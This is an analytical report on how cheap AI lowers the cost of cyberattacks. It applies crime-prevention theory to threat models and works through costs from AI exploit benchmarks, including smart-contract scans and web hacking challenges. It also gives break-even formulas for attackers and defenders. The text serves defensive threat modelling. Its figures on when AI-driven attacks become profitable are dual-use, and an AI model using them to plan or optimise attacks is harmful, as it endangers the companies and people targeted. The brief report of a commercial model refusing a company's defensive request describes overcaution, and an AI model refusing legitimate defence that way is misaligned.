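# AI misuse when each attempt becomes cheap: revising the threat model, choosing mitigations and forecasting displacement

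## How offenders weigh effort, risk and reward

A threat model is a structured account of who might misuse a system, how, how often, with what chance of success and with what harm. Security teams use it to decide which attacks to defend against. That decision depends largely on whether an attack is worth the attacker's effort, since few attackers will spend a week of skilled work on a target worth a few hundred dollars. When AI models can do that work for a few dollars, attacks that were always possible but never worth the effort become profitable, and a threat model that left them out needs revising.

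In *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, Sanabria (2026) draws a lesson from the 2016 breach of the ride-hailing company Uber: easy targets then far outnumbered the people available to attack them. The two hackers held more than 100,000 working logins to private code repositories. They ranked the organisations behind those logins by the popularity of their websites, attacked Uber because it came top, and had time to use only one other login before their arrest.

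Ten years later that shortage had eased. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that over a few weeks from 25 September 2026, one hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, with no further work from the hacker, and got into about 100 companies. Model fees were about $5,000, or $4.17 per target and roughly $50 per breach, excluding the work of turning stolen data into money. About nine attempts in ten failed. Sanabria considers this wasteful and attributes it to leaving everything to the tool, noting that operators typed instructions as bare as "fetch credit cards". A human crew with that failure rate would have lost most of its working hours, whereas each of the agents' failures cost about four dollars.

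The four dollars is the per-use, or marginal, cost, which is what the attacker spends on one more attempt. The fixed cost is what the attacker spends once, however many attempts follow, on such things as learning, tools and a way to collect the money. AI lowers both. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a set of hacking exercises that people without any security expertise can now solve in under an hour if they can install an AI coding agent, which reduces the fixed cost of learning. As for marginal cost, one full run of the prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), a research project on AI-directed extortion software, used about $0.70 of model time. Criminal gangs still favoured large victims over small ones at the time.

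The break-even point is the level of cost, success rate or reward at which an attempt just pays for itself. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) judged that the attacks it introduced, including targeted blackmail, were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but noted that language models, unlike human labor, get cheaper over time.

### The rational choice view

Situational crime prevention is the branch of criminology that deals most directly with changes of this kind. It tries to reduce crime by changing the setting in which people commit it, rather than the offender's character. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, requires that measures address highly specific forms of crime, that they change the immediate environment in a systematic and lasting way, and that they make crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable "as judged by a wide range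 of offenders". Effort is therefore what the offender thinks an offence demands, risk is the perceived chance and consequence of being caught, and reward is what the offender expects to gain. A safeguard can't deter attackers who don't know about it, though it may still stop their attempts.

The approach rests on the rational choice perspective, which the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Derek Cornish developed in the mid-1980s. They took from economics the idea that people offend to gain something, but dropped the assumption that offenders carefully maximise their gains, which fits badly with reckless and opportunistic crime. In their account, offenders want ordinary things such as money, status or excitement, and choose with limited time, ability and information. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998) adds that offenders weigh only a few benefits and risks at a time, mostly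 the immediate ones. Interviews are consistent with this, showing that offenders worry more about being caught than about the punishment that would follow, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American resource for police.

Cornish and Clarke also separate the decision to take up a kind of crime from the decision to commit a particular offence. The first can stretch over a long period, while the second is usually quick and depends on immediate circumstances. Those circumstances differ so much between offences that each type of crime needs its own analysis. A joyrider wants a car that accelerates well, while a thief who strips cars for parts may prefer an older one. By the same reasoning, a fraudster who sends messages in bulk and an extortionist who studies one victim need separate entries in a threat model, even if both use the same AI system.

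The Uber hackers had to choose their targets, so anything that made a company look obscure or unrewarding gave it some protection. At four dollars a target, an attacker can try every company, so such signals should protect companies less. Obstacles to the whole campaign, such as the need for accounts or for a buyer of the stolen data, should remain more effective.

### The 25 techniques

Cornish and Clarke's *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (2003) sorted the methods of situational prevention into 25 techniques in five groups. The table follows the version in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* and adds the nearest measures against AI misuse.

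| Group | Techniques | Nearest measures against AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Harden targets; control access to facilities; screen exits; deflect offenders; control tools and weapons | Friction, rate limits, verification |
| Increase the risks | Extend guardianship; assist natural surveillance; reduce anonymity; use place managers; strengthen formal surveillance | Verification, logging |
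| Reduce the rewards | Conceal targets; remove targets; identify property; disrupt markets; deny benefits | Backups, controls on cashing out |
| Reduce provocations | Reduce frustration and stress; avoid disputes; reduce emotional arousal; neutralise peer pressure; discourage imitation | Withholding details of attack methods |
| Remove excuses | Set rules; post instructions; alert conscience; assist compliance; control drugs and alcohol | Usage rules, on-screen warnings |

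Friction is any time, money or trouble added to each attempt, and it counts as effort. A commercial model's refusal to help with an attack is one example. Refusals can also add effort for users with a legitimate purpose. Forlini reports that when an autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company first tried to defend itself with a closed commercial model, which refused the request. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run without its developer's supervision.

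A rate limit caps how many times one account or customer can use a service in a given period. It makes the thousandth attempt harder without affecting the first. Felson and Clarke describe a similar measure in jails, which have prevented fights over telephone use by rationing each inmate's time on the phone.

Verification means checking who a user is, or whether they qualify, before giving access. It belongs to two groups because it raises effort by controlling access and, like a taxi driver's displayed ID, raises risk by reducing anonymity. Logging means keeping records of use that let a developer detect misuse and tie it to an actor. It is a form of formal surveillance, like red-light cameras and burglar alarms. If a developer can connect 1,200 attempted break-ins to one paying customer, that customer has something to fear, but only if somebody reads the records and offenders expect them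 to be read.

*Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) gives backups as an example of reducing an offender's reward. A firm that can restore its own files has less reason to pay a ransom. Backups work just as well against AI-run extortion, whatever model the attacker used and however little the attempt cost, but they do nothing against a threat to publish stolen files.

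Cornish and Clarke added the provocations group last, after the criminologist Richard Wortley objected that settings can create a motive to offend as well as an opportunity. They accepted much of his argument but kept effort, risk and reward as the default targets, because these are the ones that work on "predatory" offenders, who have resolved any scruples beforehand. Rules and warnings work mainly on "mundane" offenders, otherwise law-abiding people who still feel a need to excuse what they do.

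Researchers have tested few of the 25 techniques on online crime; the classic evaluations concern cars, shops, banks and streets. *Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), a factsheet from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, mentions evaluations of antivirus software, employee monitoring and especially warning banners, which appear to shorten the time an intruder spends inside a system.

### Whether opportunity causes crime

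For decades most criminologists would have expected such measures to achieve little. Edwin Sutherland, often called the father of the discipline, wrote in 1947 that providing an opportunity was perhaps the least important way a situation affects crime. On that view, people offend because of what they are, and opportunity decides only when and where. Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really? And so what?*, recalls that he and his colleagues at Britain's Home Office stopped short of calling opportunity a cause when they published *Crime as Opportunity* in 1976. He attributes this to both timidity and confusion about what a cause is.

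Displacement became the test of whether opportunity causes crime or only determines when and where it happens. An offence is displaced when it is blocked and reappears at another place, time or target, by another method, or as another crime. If opportunity is a cause, closing one opportunity prevents some offences instead of moving them all and leaving the total unchanged.

Steering-column locks gave early evidence both for and against displacement. England required them only on new cars, and thefts shifted to older ones, but Germany required them on all cars, and thefts fell at once and stayed down. By 1998, British suicides had fallen as domestic gas became nontoxic, and motorcycle thefts had fallen after helmet laws. Drawing on this and other evidence, Felson and Clarke declared that opportunity causes crime.

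Their argument from logic is weaker than their evidence. They reason that opportunity is a cause of crime because no crime can occur without it. Oxygen is a cause of house fires in the same sense, and the argument doesn't show how many offences a given measure would prevent. Clarke concedes in an endnote that, strictly speaking, the displacement findings show that situational prevention is effective, not that opportunity is a cause. The concession matters little for revising a threat model, because the practical question is whether the total number of offences falls.

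Safeguards on commercial AI models resemble the English steering-lock rule, with open-weight models in the place of the older cars. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Forlini that attackers can use similarly capable open models that are potentially harder to set up but less expensive. Switching should therefore appeal most to an attacker who plans a great many attempts, since they set up the model once and save money on each attempt.

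### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five forms, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI misuse:

- **Spatial:** the offender moves to another location, as when a banned customer goes to a different AI provider or to an illicit reseller, a seller of unauthorised access to a commercial model.
- **Temporal:** the offender waits, perhaps until a usage cap resets.
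- **Target:** the offender drops a well-defended company for a weaker one.
- **Tactical:** the offender changes method and does by hand what the model refused to do.
- **Offence:** the offender takes up another crime, such as selling stolen data instead of demanding a ransom for it.

The Center uses "displacement" only for changes made by the same offender. If a newcomer takes the place of someone the police have arrested, that is "replacement". Displacement can still leave things better than before. If a measure prevents 100 crimes in one area and 50 reappear nearby, there are 50 fewer crimes overall. The Center calls a shift to less harmful crime "benign". "Malign" displacement makes things worse, for instance by moving crime to more vulnerable victims. If an attacker switches from a monitored AI service to a model running on their own machine, the displacement could be malign in a different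 way, because the developer can no longer see the misuse.

Diffusion of benefits is the opposite of displacement: crime also falls beyond the places or targets that a measure covers. Felson and Clarke attribute this to offenders overestimating the measure's reach. A wave of bans at one AI company might reduce misuse at others if users there believed that companies shared the names of banned users.

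Rational choice theory predicts that offenders will displace when the benefits outweigh the costs. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, compare crimes by their "choice-structuring properties", the opportunities, costs and benefits specific to each. According to Ife and colleagues, moving an operation elsewhere takes cybercriminals almost no money or effort compared with the same move in the physical world, so findings of little displacement from car parks and shopping streets may not hold online.

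### Offenders who seem not to count the cost

Some attackers are less constrained by effort and risk than an ordinary thief. An ideologue may accept prison, an impulsive offender may not think about the risks, and a state intelligence service has money, patience and protection from arrest. If such attackers do not weigh effort, risk and reward, making each attempt harder will not stop them.

Clarke argues in the 1997 book that all offenders take some account of the risks and difficulties of a situation, however determined or emotionally aroused they are. He cites baggage screening, which virtually eliminated aircraft hijackings, and the introduction of caller identification in New Jersey, which seems to have substantially cut obscene phone calls, an offence few people would have called calculated. Besides money, the rewards of crime include revenge, excitement and the respect of peers, according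 to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, and a defender can try to deny these too. Ife and colleagues mention that the framework has been adapted for counter-terrorism.

The approach needs only some attackers to respond. If a measure deters a third of them, it prevents their attempts whatever the other two-thirds do. But baggage screening, one of Clarke's examples, works by physically keeping weapons off aircraft, so its success is poor evidence that a committed attacker would respond to an extra hour or an extra fifty dollars.

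State-backed groups do try to save time and labour. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes an actor whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage and who used AI to automate much of the work of attacking Ukrainian and European government targets, which sped up the attacks. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) expects such automation to cut the labour costs of states' attacks and intensify competition between states, but it also expects that the desire to avoid undue escalation will still matter. Fees and delays will therefore have little effect on an intelligence service, but the risk of public exposure might deter it.

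Deterring only some attackers helps most when the harm comes from the volume of attempts, because each attacker who gives up means hundreds fewer attempts. When a single success would do grave harm, most of the danger comes from the few attackers who are not deterred. A threat model has to treat them separately, with measures that block the attack outright.

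## Measuring what one misuse attempt costs

Whether an attack is profitable depends first on what each attempt costs the attacker, and the AI model's fee is only part of that cost. To estimate it, an analyst starts by choosing one specific kind of attack and listing all its expenses, separating per-use costs from fixed ones. AI companies bill by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long.

| Expense | Per-use part | Fixed part |
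|---|---|---|
| Model use | Tokens for each run | Hardware and set-up, if the attacker runs the model |
| Human time | Choosing targets, checking results | Learning, building and testing the agent |
| Access | Replacing accounts after bans | Opening the first account |
| Tools | Servers and data paid for by use | Software |
| Collecting the proceeds | Middlemen's cut of each payoff | Finding a buyer or a route for the money |

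Failed attempts don't have their own row because the next step accounts for them, by dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate to get the cost per success. Suppose an attempt costs $2: 50 cents for model use, 50 cents for its share of an account that the provider will eventually ban, and $1 for somebody's time. If one attempt in a hundred works, a success costs $200.

Some expenses, such as a middleman's cut, arise only after a success, and the attacker must also recover the fixed cost. The full sum is:

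cost per success = c/p + s + F/n

Here c is the cost per attempt, p the success rate, s the cost of collecting one payoff, F the fixed cost and n the number of successes the attacker spreads it over. A fixed cost of $10,000 adds $1,000 to the cost of each success if there are ten, and $10 if there are a thousand.

Human time is usually the hardest item to estimate, and the amount needed has changed quickly. In an earlier trial using RAND's hacking exercises, people with AI tools gained no statistically significant advantage and almost never solved the harder ones. Novices can now solve the exercises with an AI agent. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, adds that a model can make an attack much cheaper by taking over only the expert's step, even if a person directs the rest. It therefore helps to estimate the cost of each step separately.

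### How fast model prices fall

Published estimates of how much AI prices fall each year range from less than twofold to several hundredfold, and in one series prices rise. The estimates differ mostly because the studies hold different things constant.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, asked how the price of a fixed test score changes. They took archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the tokens each model used on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. They kept the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and fitted this equation to each test:

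log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · time

The logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where each further point is harder to gain or lose. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price over time at a constant score. That price fell five- to tenfold a year, though the software engineering estimate uses only 21 data points. Over the same period, the price of running the most capable models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because those models were larger and generated more text while reasoning.

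The price of a given task can fall while the price of running the best model rises. Suppose this year's best model does a task for $100. Next year a small model may do the same task for $15, while the new best model costs $500 a run and does things no model could do before.

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured prices across the whole market, not just the lowest ones. They used a regression to compare list prices on a large online marketplace for AI models, holding capability, speed and other features constant and giving heavily used models more weight. The quality-adjusted price per token fell 71 percent a year, or by a factor of about 3.4. One would expect this average to fall more slowly than the lowest prices, since it includes models that few buyers seeking a low price would choose. Gundlach and colleagues also found slower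 declines, by almost a factor of two, when they included every model in their data.

Cottier and colleagues (2025) give the highest estimates of the yearly fall in price, from about 10-fold to nearly 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap with their own results partly to that study's earlier starting date and partly to its use of prices per token, which don't reflect that newer models use more tokens. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked five benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI and found that the cost of a given performance had fallen thirteenfold a year since 2023. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) relays the example of a graduate-level science test on which a score of 75 percent cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 in mid-2026.

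*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) is the main reason for caution. Its quality-adjusted index of list prices per token fell only about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95 percent interval: 10 to 59 percent). Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task. The per-task result does not contradict Roodman's, because Zhu's task data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch's data.

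The price of a fixed capability is usually the right series for a threat model, because an attacker who makes thousands of attempts has good reason to use the cheapest model that works. At a price decline of five- to tenfold a year, an attack step that needs $1,000 of model use today would need $100 to $200 in a year and $10 to $40 in two. Attackers with small budgets get a new capability later than those with large budgets, but the wait may be short for advanced capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year at the highest science scores they examined, against 1.7-fold at the lowest.

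In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. A capability that only a few companies sell today may therefore be available on a home computer at about the time it becomes cheap.

These rates come mostly from examinations and coding tests, so they are a starting assumption for fraud or hacking, and direct measurements are better where possible. The decline was also uneven. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices changed in only 3.5 percent of the weeks a model was on sale, and that the fall came from new models entering the market. Half the total fall in Zhu's index happened in two months of 2025, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. A security team would do better to repeat its estimate after each important model release than once a year.

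### A scan of 2,849 smart contracts

The clearest worked example of cost per success comes from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money without human involvement. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly, so researchers can price an attack by running it on a simulated copy of the blockchain. In a project for Anthropic's fellows programme and the research training programme MATS, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built a benchmark, SCONE-bench, from 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025.

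A benchmark of contracts with known flaws can't show whether an attack is profitable, because someone has already found the flaws. The researchers therefore ran a second test on contracts with no known flaw. From 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain over six months, they kept the 2,849 that traded a standard type of token, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available to trade. In October 2025 they had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, search each contract and try to write a working exploit. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated revenue.

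GPT-5 was the cheaper of the two, and its costs break down as follows:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per scan | $3,476 ÷ 2,849 | $1.22 |
| Success rate | 2 ÷ 2,849 | 0.07% |
| Cost per flaw | $3,476 ÷ 2 | $1,738 |
| Revenue per flaw | $3,694 ÷ 2 | $1,847 |
| Net per flaw | $1,847 − $1,738 | $109 |

Nearly all the money went on scans that found nothing. Xiao and colleagues call their figure a rough upper bound on operating costs because an attacker could choose more carefully which contracts to scan.

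However, two successes are too few to estimate the cost per flaw precisely. If flaws turn up at random at a constant rate, the 95 percent interval runs from about $480 to $14,000 per flaw. The profit also depended on one flaw worth roughly $2,500. If both flaws had been worth only as much as the smaller one, the result would have been a loss.

The $109 also leaves out the time spent building the agent. Each agent started the test with a million units of the blockchain's currency, which a real attacker would have to own or borrow. Someone else may also reach the money first. An independent security researcher rescued the funds exposed by the first flaw, and a real attacker drained about $1,000 through the second four days after the agent found it. The study therefore shows that such a scan could roughly cover the cost of its model use in late 2025, but not that it would earn an attacker a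 living.

Over four generations of Claude models, released within about six months, the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2 percent, so the same computing budget buys about 3.4 times as many successful exploits. (A chart in the same study shows a fall of 65.8 percent, or 2.9 times as many.) These figures cover only successful runs. If failed scans also became 70.2 percent cheaper and nothing else changed, the cost per flaw would drop to about $518 and the net gain would rise about twelvefold, from $109 to about $1,329.

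### Costs on later benchmarks

By 2026, researchers were reporting costs for harder and more varied exploits. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, gave agents 200 contracts that attackers had exploited and scored each agent by the share of the original attacker's profit it could reproduce. GPT-5.5 scored 43.7 percent at $2.39 a contract. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 36.6 percent at $0.37, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2 percent at $14.92. The most expensive of the three was the least effective, so a threat model based only on the cost of using the best-known models can badly overstate an attacker's costs. Huang and colleagues told the agents what type of flaw to look for and in which function, so their figures exclude the cost of searching for flaws, which accounted for nearly all of the spending in the 2,849-contract scan.

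Flaws in ordinary software cost more to exploit. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) covers 869 known vulnerabilities from the ExploitGym benchmark, which draws on software such as the Linux kernel and the engine inside the Chrome browser. GPT-5.5 cost $35.43 per case and succeeded in 129 cases (15 percent), or $239 per success. A system of parallel agents running GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 157 cases at about $116 each. The same system running the earlier GLM-5.2 had the lowest cost per success, about $53.

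The most dramatic results measure simulated revenue and reveal little about cost. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, updated SCONE-bench with 12 recent exploits and reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated funds and that simulated revenue had been doubling every 0.7 months in Anthropic's latest models. These revenues came from contracts already known to be vulnerable, and they belong on the reward side of a threat model. Even there, they need careful interpretation because, in the original SCONE-bench study, two flaws accounted for 92 percent of the value taken from contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended.

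### Fifty dollars against a hundred thousand

Goldman (2026), in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, reports a widely quoted comparison from Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz. AI agents completed their hacking challenges for under $50 in model costs, compared with close to $100,000 for human researchers, a ratio of about 2,000 to one.

For *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Wiz Research and Irregular built ten websites, each with a weakness modelled on a real incident, and hid a string of text in each for the agent to retrieve as proof of success. Three models from 2025 each solved the same nine challenges. Including failed runs, each success cost under $1 for six of the challenges and between $1 and $10 for the other three, which is consistent with the $50 total.

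Goldman's human figure may come from the study's list of bounties, which companies pay for reports of such weaknesses. These add up to $92,300, including $12,000 for the challenge that no agent solved. A bounty reflects what the finding was worth to the company, not what the researcher's time cost, and an experienced tester may earn a large one for an afternoon's work. The study does not report the tester's hours on the ten challenges, so it cannot support a ratio of labour costs.

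The setting also favoured the agents. Each site contained a weakness, and the agent could stop once it found the hidden text. When the researchers pointed agents at the whole domain instead of one site, the agents solved fewer challenges and the cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, though it stayed between $1 and $10. The companies state that their metric excludes the cost of developing the agent, fitting it to a target and employing a person to work alongside it. It also excludes the cost of turning access into money, because the measurement ends when the agent finds the hidden text.

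In a real incident, Wiz asked an AI agent to find how an intruder had entered a customer's system. After an hour and about 500 actions, the agent had found nothing. A human investigator who started from scratch found the entry point in about five minutes. The agent had kept to the few leads it received at the start, so better instructions might have helped, but five minutes of an expert's time could well have been the cheaper option.

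Repeating runs helps only on targets where the agent sometimes succeeds. On three of the challenges, agents succeeded in 30 to 60 percent of runs, at around $2 per run. At 30 percent, five independent runs give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. On the tenth challenge, no run succeeded, and more runs would only have added cost. An average success rate across all ten would hide this difference, so a threat model should use the success rate on targets like those the attacker would face.

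### Common errors

Changes in token prices can overstate or understate changes in the cost of an attack. In the invented $2 attempt, a tenfold fall in token prices would cut the total by only 22 percent, to $1.55, because the cost of the account and the human time would not change. A newer model may have a lower price per token but cost more per task because it generates far more tokens. It may also need fewer tokens, as the later Claude models did, which would make an attack cheaper even if the price per token stayed the same.

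Ignoring failed attempts produces larger mistakes. The smart contract scan cost $1.22 per contract but $1,738 per flaw, more than a thousand times as much. Some benchmark scores don't show failed runs. In SCONE-bench's headline results, a contract counts as exploited if any of eight runs succeeds, so the cost of that success has to include all eight.

List prices may also differ from what an attacker pays. Zhu notes that public prices leave out bulk discounts and enterprise agreements, so even lawful customers may pay less. In the incident Wiz investigated, the intruder had stolen cloud credentials and used them to call AI models at the customer's expense, so the intruder's cost of model use was whatever it took to obtain the credentials. Someone who buys access from an illicit reseller pays the reseller's price.

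An attacker who runs an open-weight model pays for hardware and electricity, or rents a server. Gundlach and colleagues expect competition to keep commercial prices for open-weight models close to the cost of the hardware needed, so a model's cheapest commercial price is a reasonable first estimate of the attacker's cost. That estimate may be too low for an attacker who uses the hardware only occasionally.

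Since defenders rarely know how an attacker gets access, they can repeat the calculation at several prices. At list price, the smart contract scan netted $109 for each of the two flaws it found. At a tenth of list price, it would have netted about $1,670 per flaw.

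## Working out which attacks become worth making

One more attempt is worth making when its expected profit is above zero:

expected profit per attempt = success rate × reward − per-use cost − added friction − expected penalty

The expected reward is the success rate multiplied by the reward, or the average take per attempt, counting failures. The reward is net of the cost of collecting it, such as a middleman's cut. Added friction is measured in money, even when it is a delay. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss, both as the attacker sees them. For example, a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $50,000 reduces the value of each attempt by 50 cents.

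The formula leaves out fixed costs. The attacker starts only if the total profit from all attempts would cover them.

### How much friction removes the profit

Friction deters an attempt when it costs the attacker at least as much as the profit they would otherwise expect. Each dollar that cheaper AI saves the attacker therefore requires another dollar of friction. The per-use cost can't fall below zero, so the friction needed never exceeds the expected reward.

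In the 2025 scan of 2,849 smart contracts, average revenue was about $1.30 per contract and the cost was $1.22, so an added cost of 8 cents per scan would have removed the profit. If the cost of a scan fell by 70 percent, removing the profit would take about 93 cents per scan. Even if scanning were free, it would take only $1.30.

A profit of 93 cents a scan would total about $2,650 over all 2,849 scans, enough to cover $1,000 spent on building the agent. At the original 8 cents, the total would be only about $230.

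Friction is most practical against attacks that depend on a great many cheap failures, because the expected reward per attempt is small. If an attack pays $1,000 but works once in 10,000 attempts, 10 cents of friction per attempt is always enough to remove the expected profit, and most legitimate customers would put up with that. If it works once in ten attempts, the friction needed could reach $100, which few customers would accept for each use. A better model can change which attacks friction suits, because it may raise the success rate as well as lower the cost of each attempt.

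### What share of attacks a defence must block

A defender can also make attacks unprofitable by stopping enough of them. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, derive the share required from a game-theoretic model of attackers and defenders. If an attack costs c, pays b when it succeeds and meets a defence that blocks a share p of attacks, the attacker's expected payoff is b(1 − p) − c. The payoff is negative when:

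share blocked > 1 − cost/reward

An attack that costs $100 per attempt and earns $1,000 when it succeeds is unprofitable if the defence blocks more than 90 percent of attempts. If the cost falls to $1, the defence must block more than 99.9 percent to keep the attack unprofitable, which means letting through fewer than one attempt in a thousand instead of fewer than one in ten.

As the cost of an attack approaches zero, the share of attacks that a defence must block approaches 100 percent, which few defences can achieve. Friction lowers that share because it adds to the attacker's cost. Adding $10 of friction to the $1 attack lowers it from 99.9 to 98.9 percent, so the defence can let through 11 times as many attacks.

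The model assumes that every unblocked attack succeeds. If some would fail anyway, the expected reward replaces the reward. In the smart contract scan, blocking about 6 percent of the exploits would have removed the profit. If scanning cost 70 percent less, the defence would have to block about 72 percent.

The share of attacks a defence blocks may also change. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker whose spending on AI both strengthens the attack and erodes the defence. The attacker gains more from this erosion when the defender has invested more. A defence that blocks 99.9 percent of attacks when tested may therefore block a smaller share once attackers have adapted to it. Neither model is fitted to data on real attacks, so they show which quantities matter but don't predict how many attacks will occur.

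### Why many possible attacks never happened

The blocking condition applies to defended targets. An attack on an undefended target is worth making whenever the expected reward exceeds the cost, but many badly defended people and companies have gone years without serious harm.

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that someone attacking in bulk must make a profit averaged over everyone they try, so the existence of some profitable victims isn't enough to make the attack worthwhile. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of everyone's dogs would cost more than those accounts would yield.

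Cheap AI can make an attack profitable by lowering the cost of researching each target. Suppose the research takes $5 of a person's time and one target in a thousand yields $1,000. The expected reward is $1 per attempt, so the attacker loses $4 on average. If a model can do the research for 10 cents, the attacker instead makes an average of 90 cents per attempt, even though the targets are no richer or more careless.

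Small organisations have had similar protection, which Irregular calls "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees faced little risk of an expert intrusion, however weak its defences were, because the experts had more valuable targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) makes the argument at greater length for what it calls trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install updates. It cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication and 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

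Murphy and Stone suggest that managers underinvest in defences because they expect few attacks or little damage, and that this expectation was fairly accurate until recently. Attacks needed skilled people at many steps, and they were scarce, partly because lawful software jobs paid well. The threat of prosecution deterred some of those who remained. AI removes much of the need for labour. Murphy and Stone expect many companies to improve their defences only after attacks have done substantial damage.

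The hacker whose agents attacked more than 1,200 websites in autumn 2026 paid roughly $50 in model fees per breach. At that price, any company was worth attacking if its data would bring in more than $50 after the cost of selling it.

The argument is strongest for attacks that software can carry out from start to finish. It is weaker where someone has to negotiate a ransom or find a buyer for each small company's data, because that work may cost more than the attacker can make from the company. Irregular also sells security services, so it has an interest in persuading small companies that they are exposed.

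### Break-even points for attackers and defenders

Defenders can use the same cheap tools, but they may earn less from them. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) compared attackers and defenders using A1, an agent that lets a language model read a smart contract, write an exploit and test it on a copy of the blockchain. The model sees the result of each test and has up to five tries.

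A1 ran twice with each of six models on 36 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2021 and 2025. At least one run succeeded on 26 of the contracts. A run cost between $0.01 and $3.59, depending on the model. The most expensive model, o3-pro, succeeded in 54.2 percent of its runs, at roughly $6.60 per success. Gemini Flash cost about 3 cents a run and succeeded in 15.3 percent of its runs, at roughly 20 cents per success. But Gemini Flash succeeded on only 8 of the contracts, compared with 23 for o3-pro, so its low cost would not help an attacker with the harder ones.

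Every contract in that test had a known flaw. To estimate when it would pay to search contracts at large, Gervais and Zhou assumed that one in 1,000 has an exploitable flaw, that a scan costs $3, and that an attacker and a defender with the same tool are equally likely to find the flaw first. The attacker takes the full value of the exploit, V, while the defender receives a bounty of 10 percent. The expected profits per scan are:

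attacker: 0.001 × V/2 − $3

defender: 0.001 × 0.1 × V/2 − $3

The attacker breaks even at $6,000 and the defender at $60,000. If only one contract in 100,000 has a flaw, these break-even points rise to $600,000 and $6 million. A $100,000 exploit would also pay for about 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw would pay for about 3,300.

Two of the assumptions make both break-even points too low. O3-pro's runs cost $3.59 on average, not the assumed $3, and using the higher figure would raise both points by a fifth. The formula also assumes that a scan always finds the flaw if there is one, but o3-pro failed in almost half its runs.

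Cheaper scanning would lower both break-even points, but the defender's would still be ten times the attacker's. If a scan cost 30 cents, the attacker would need an exploit worth $600 and the defender one worth $6,000. The difference comes entirely from the bounty, so it applies to outside researchers who search for a reward. A contract's owner, who stands to lose the full amount, has about as much reason to pay for a scan as the attacker does.

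A1's chance of success also falls with delay. For 19 past incidents, Gervais and Zhou measured how long the flaw had existed before someone exploited it. They then simulated how often A1 would produce a working exploit within that time. Across the six models, the chance was 14 to 47 percent if the run started immediately, 8 to 27 percent after a day and 6 to 21 percent after a week. (The paper's abstract gives a much steeper fall, from 86–89 percent to 6–21 percent, but the higher range counts only whether a run finishes in time, while the lower one also requires it to succeed.)

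The simulation represents a defender racing past attackers. Delay can also reduce the profit of an attacker who has competitors, even if waiting itself costs nothing, because someone else may take the money or fix the flaw first. In A1's case, a week's delay reduced the chance of success by more than half, which had the same effect on expected reward as blocking that share of attempts. The delay would reduce total harm only if defenders used the time, since otherwise another attacker could take the money.

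### What criminals have done with AI

If per-use cost had been the main obstacle to most online crime, criminals should have adopted AI widely and profited from it. Two studies published in 2026 looked for evidence of this in discussions among criminals.

The larger study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), draws on 97,895 threads about AI from cybercrime forums, dated November 2022 to December 2025. The researchers used software to sort the threads by topic, read about 3,200 of them closely, and then examined a further sample running to 10 July 2026.

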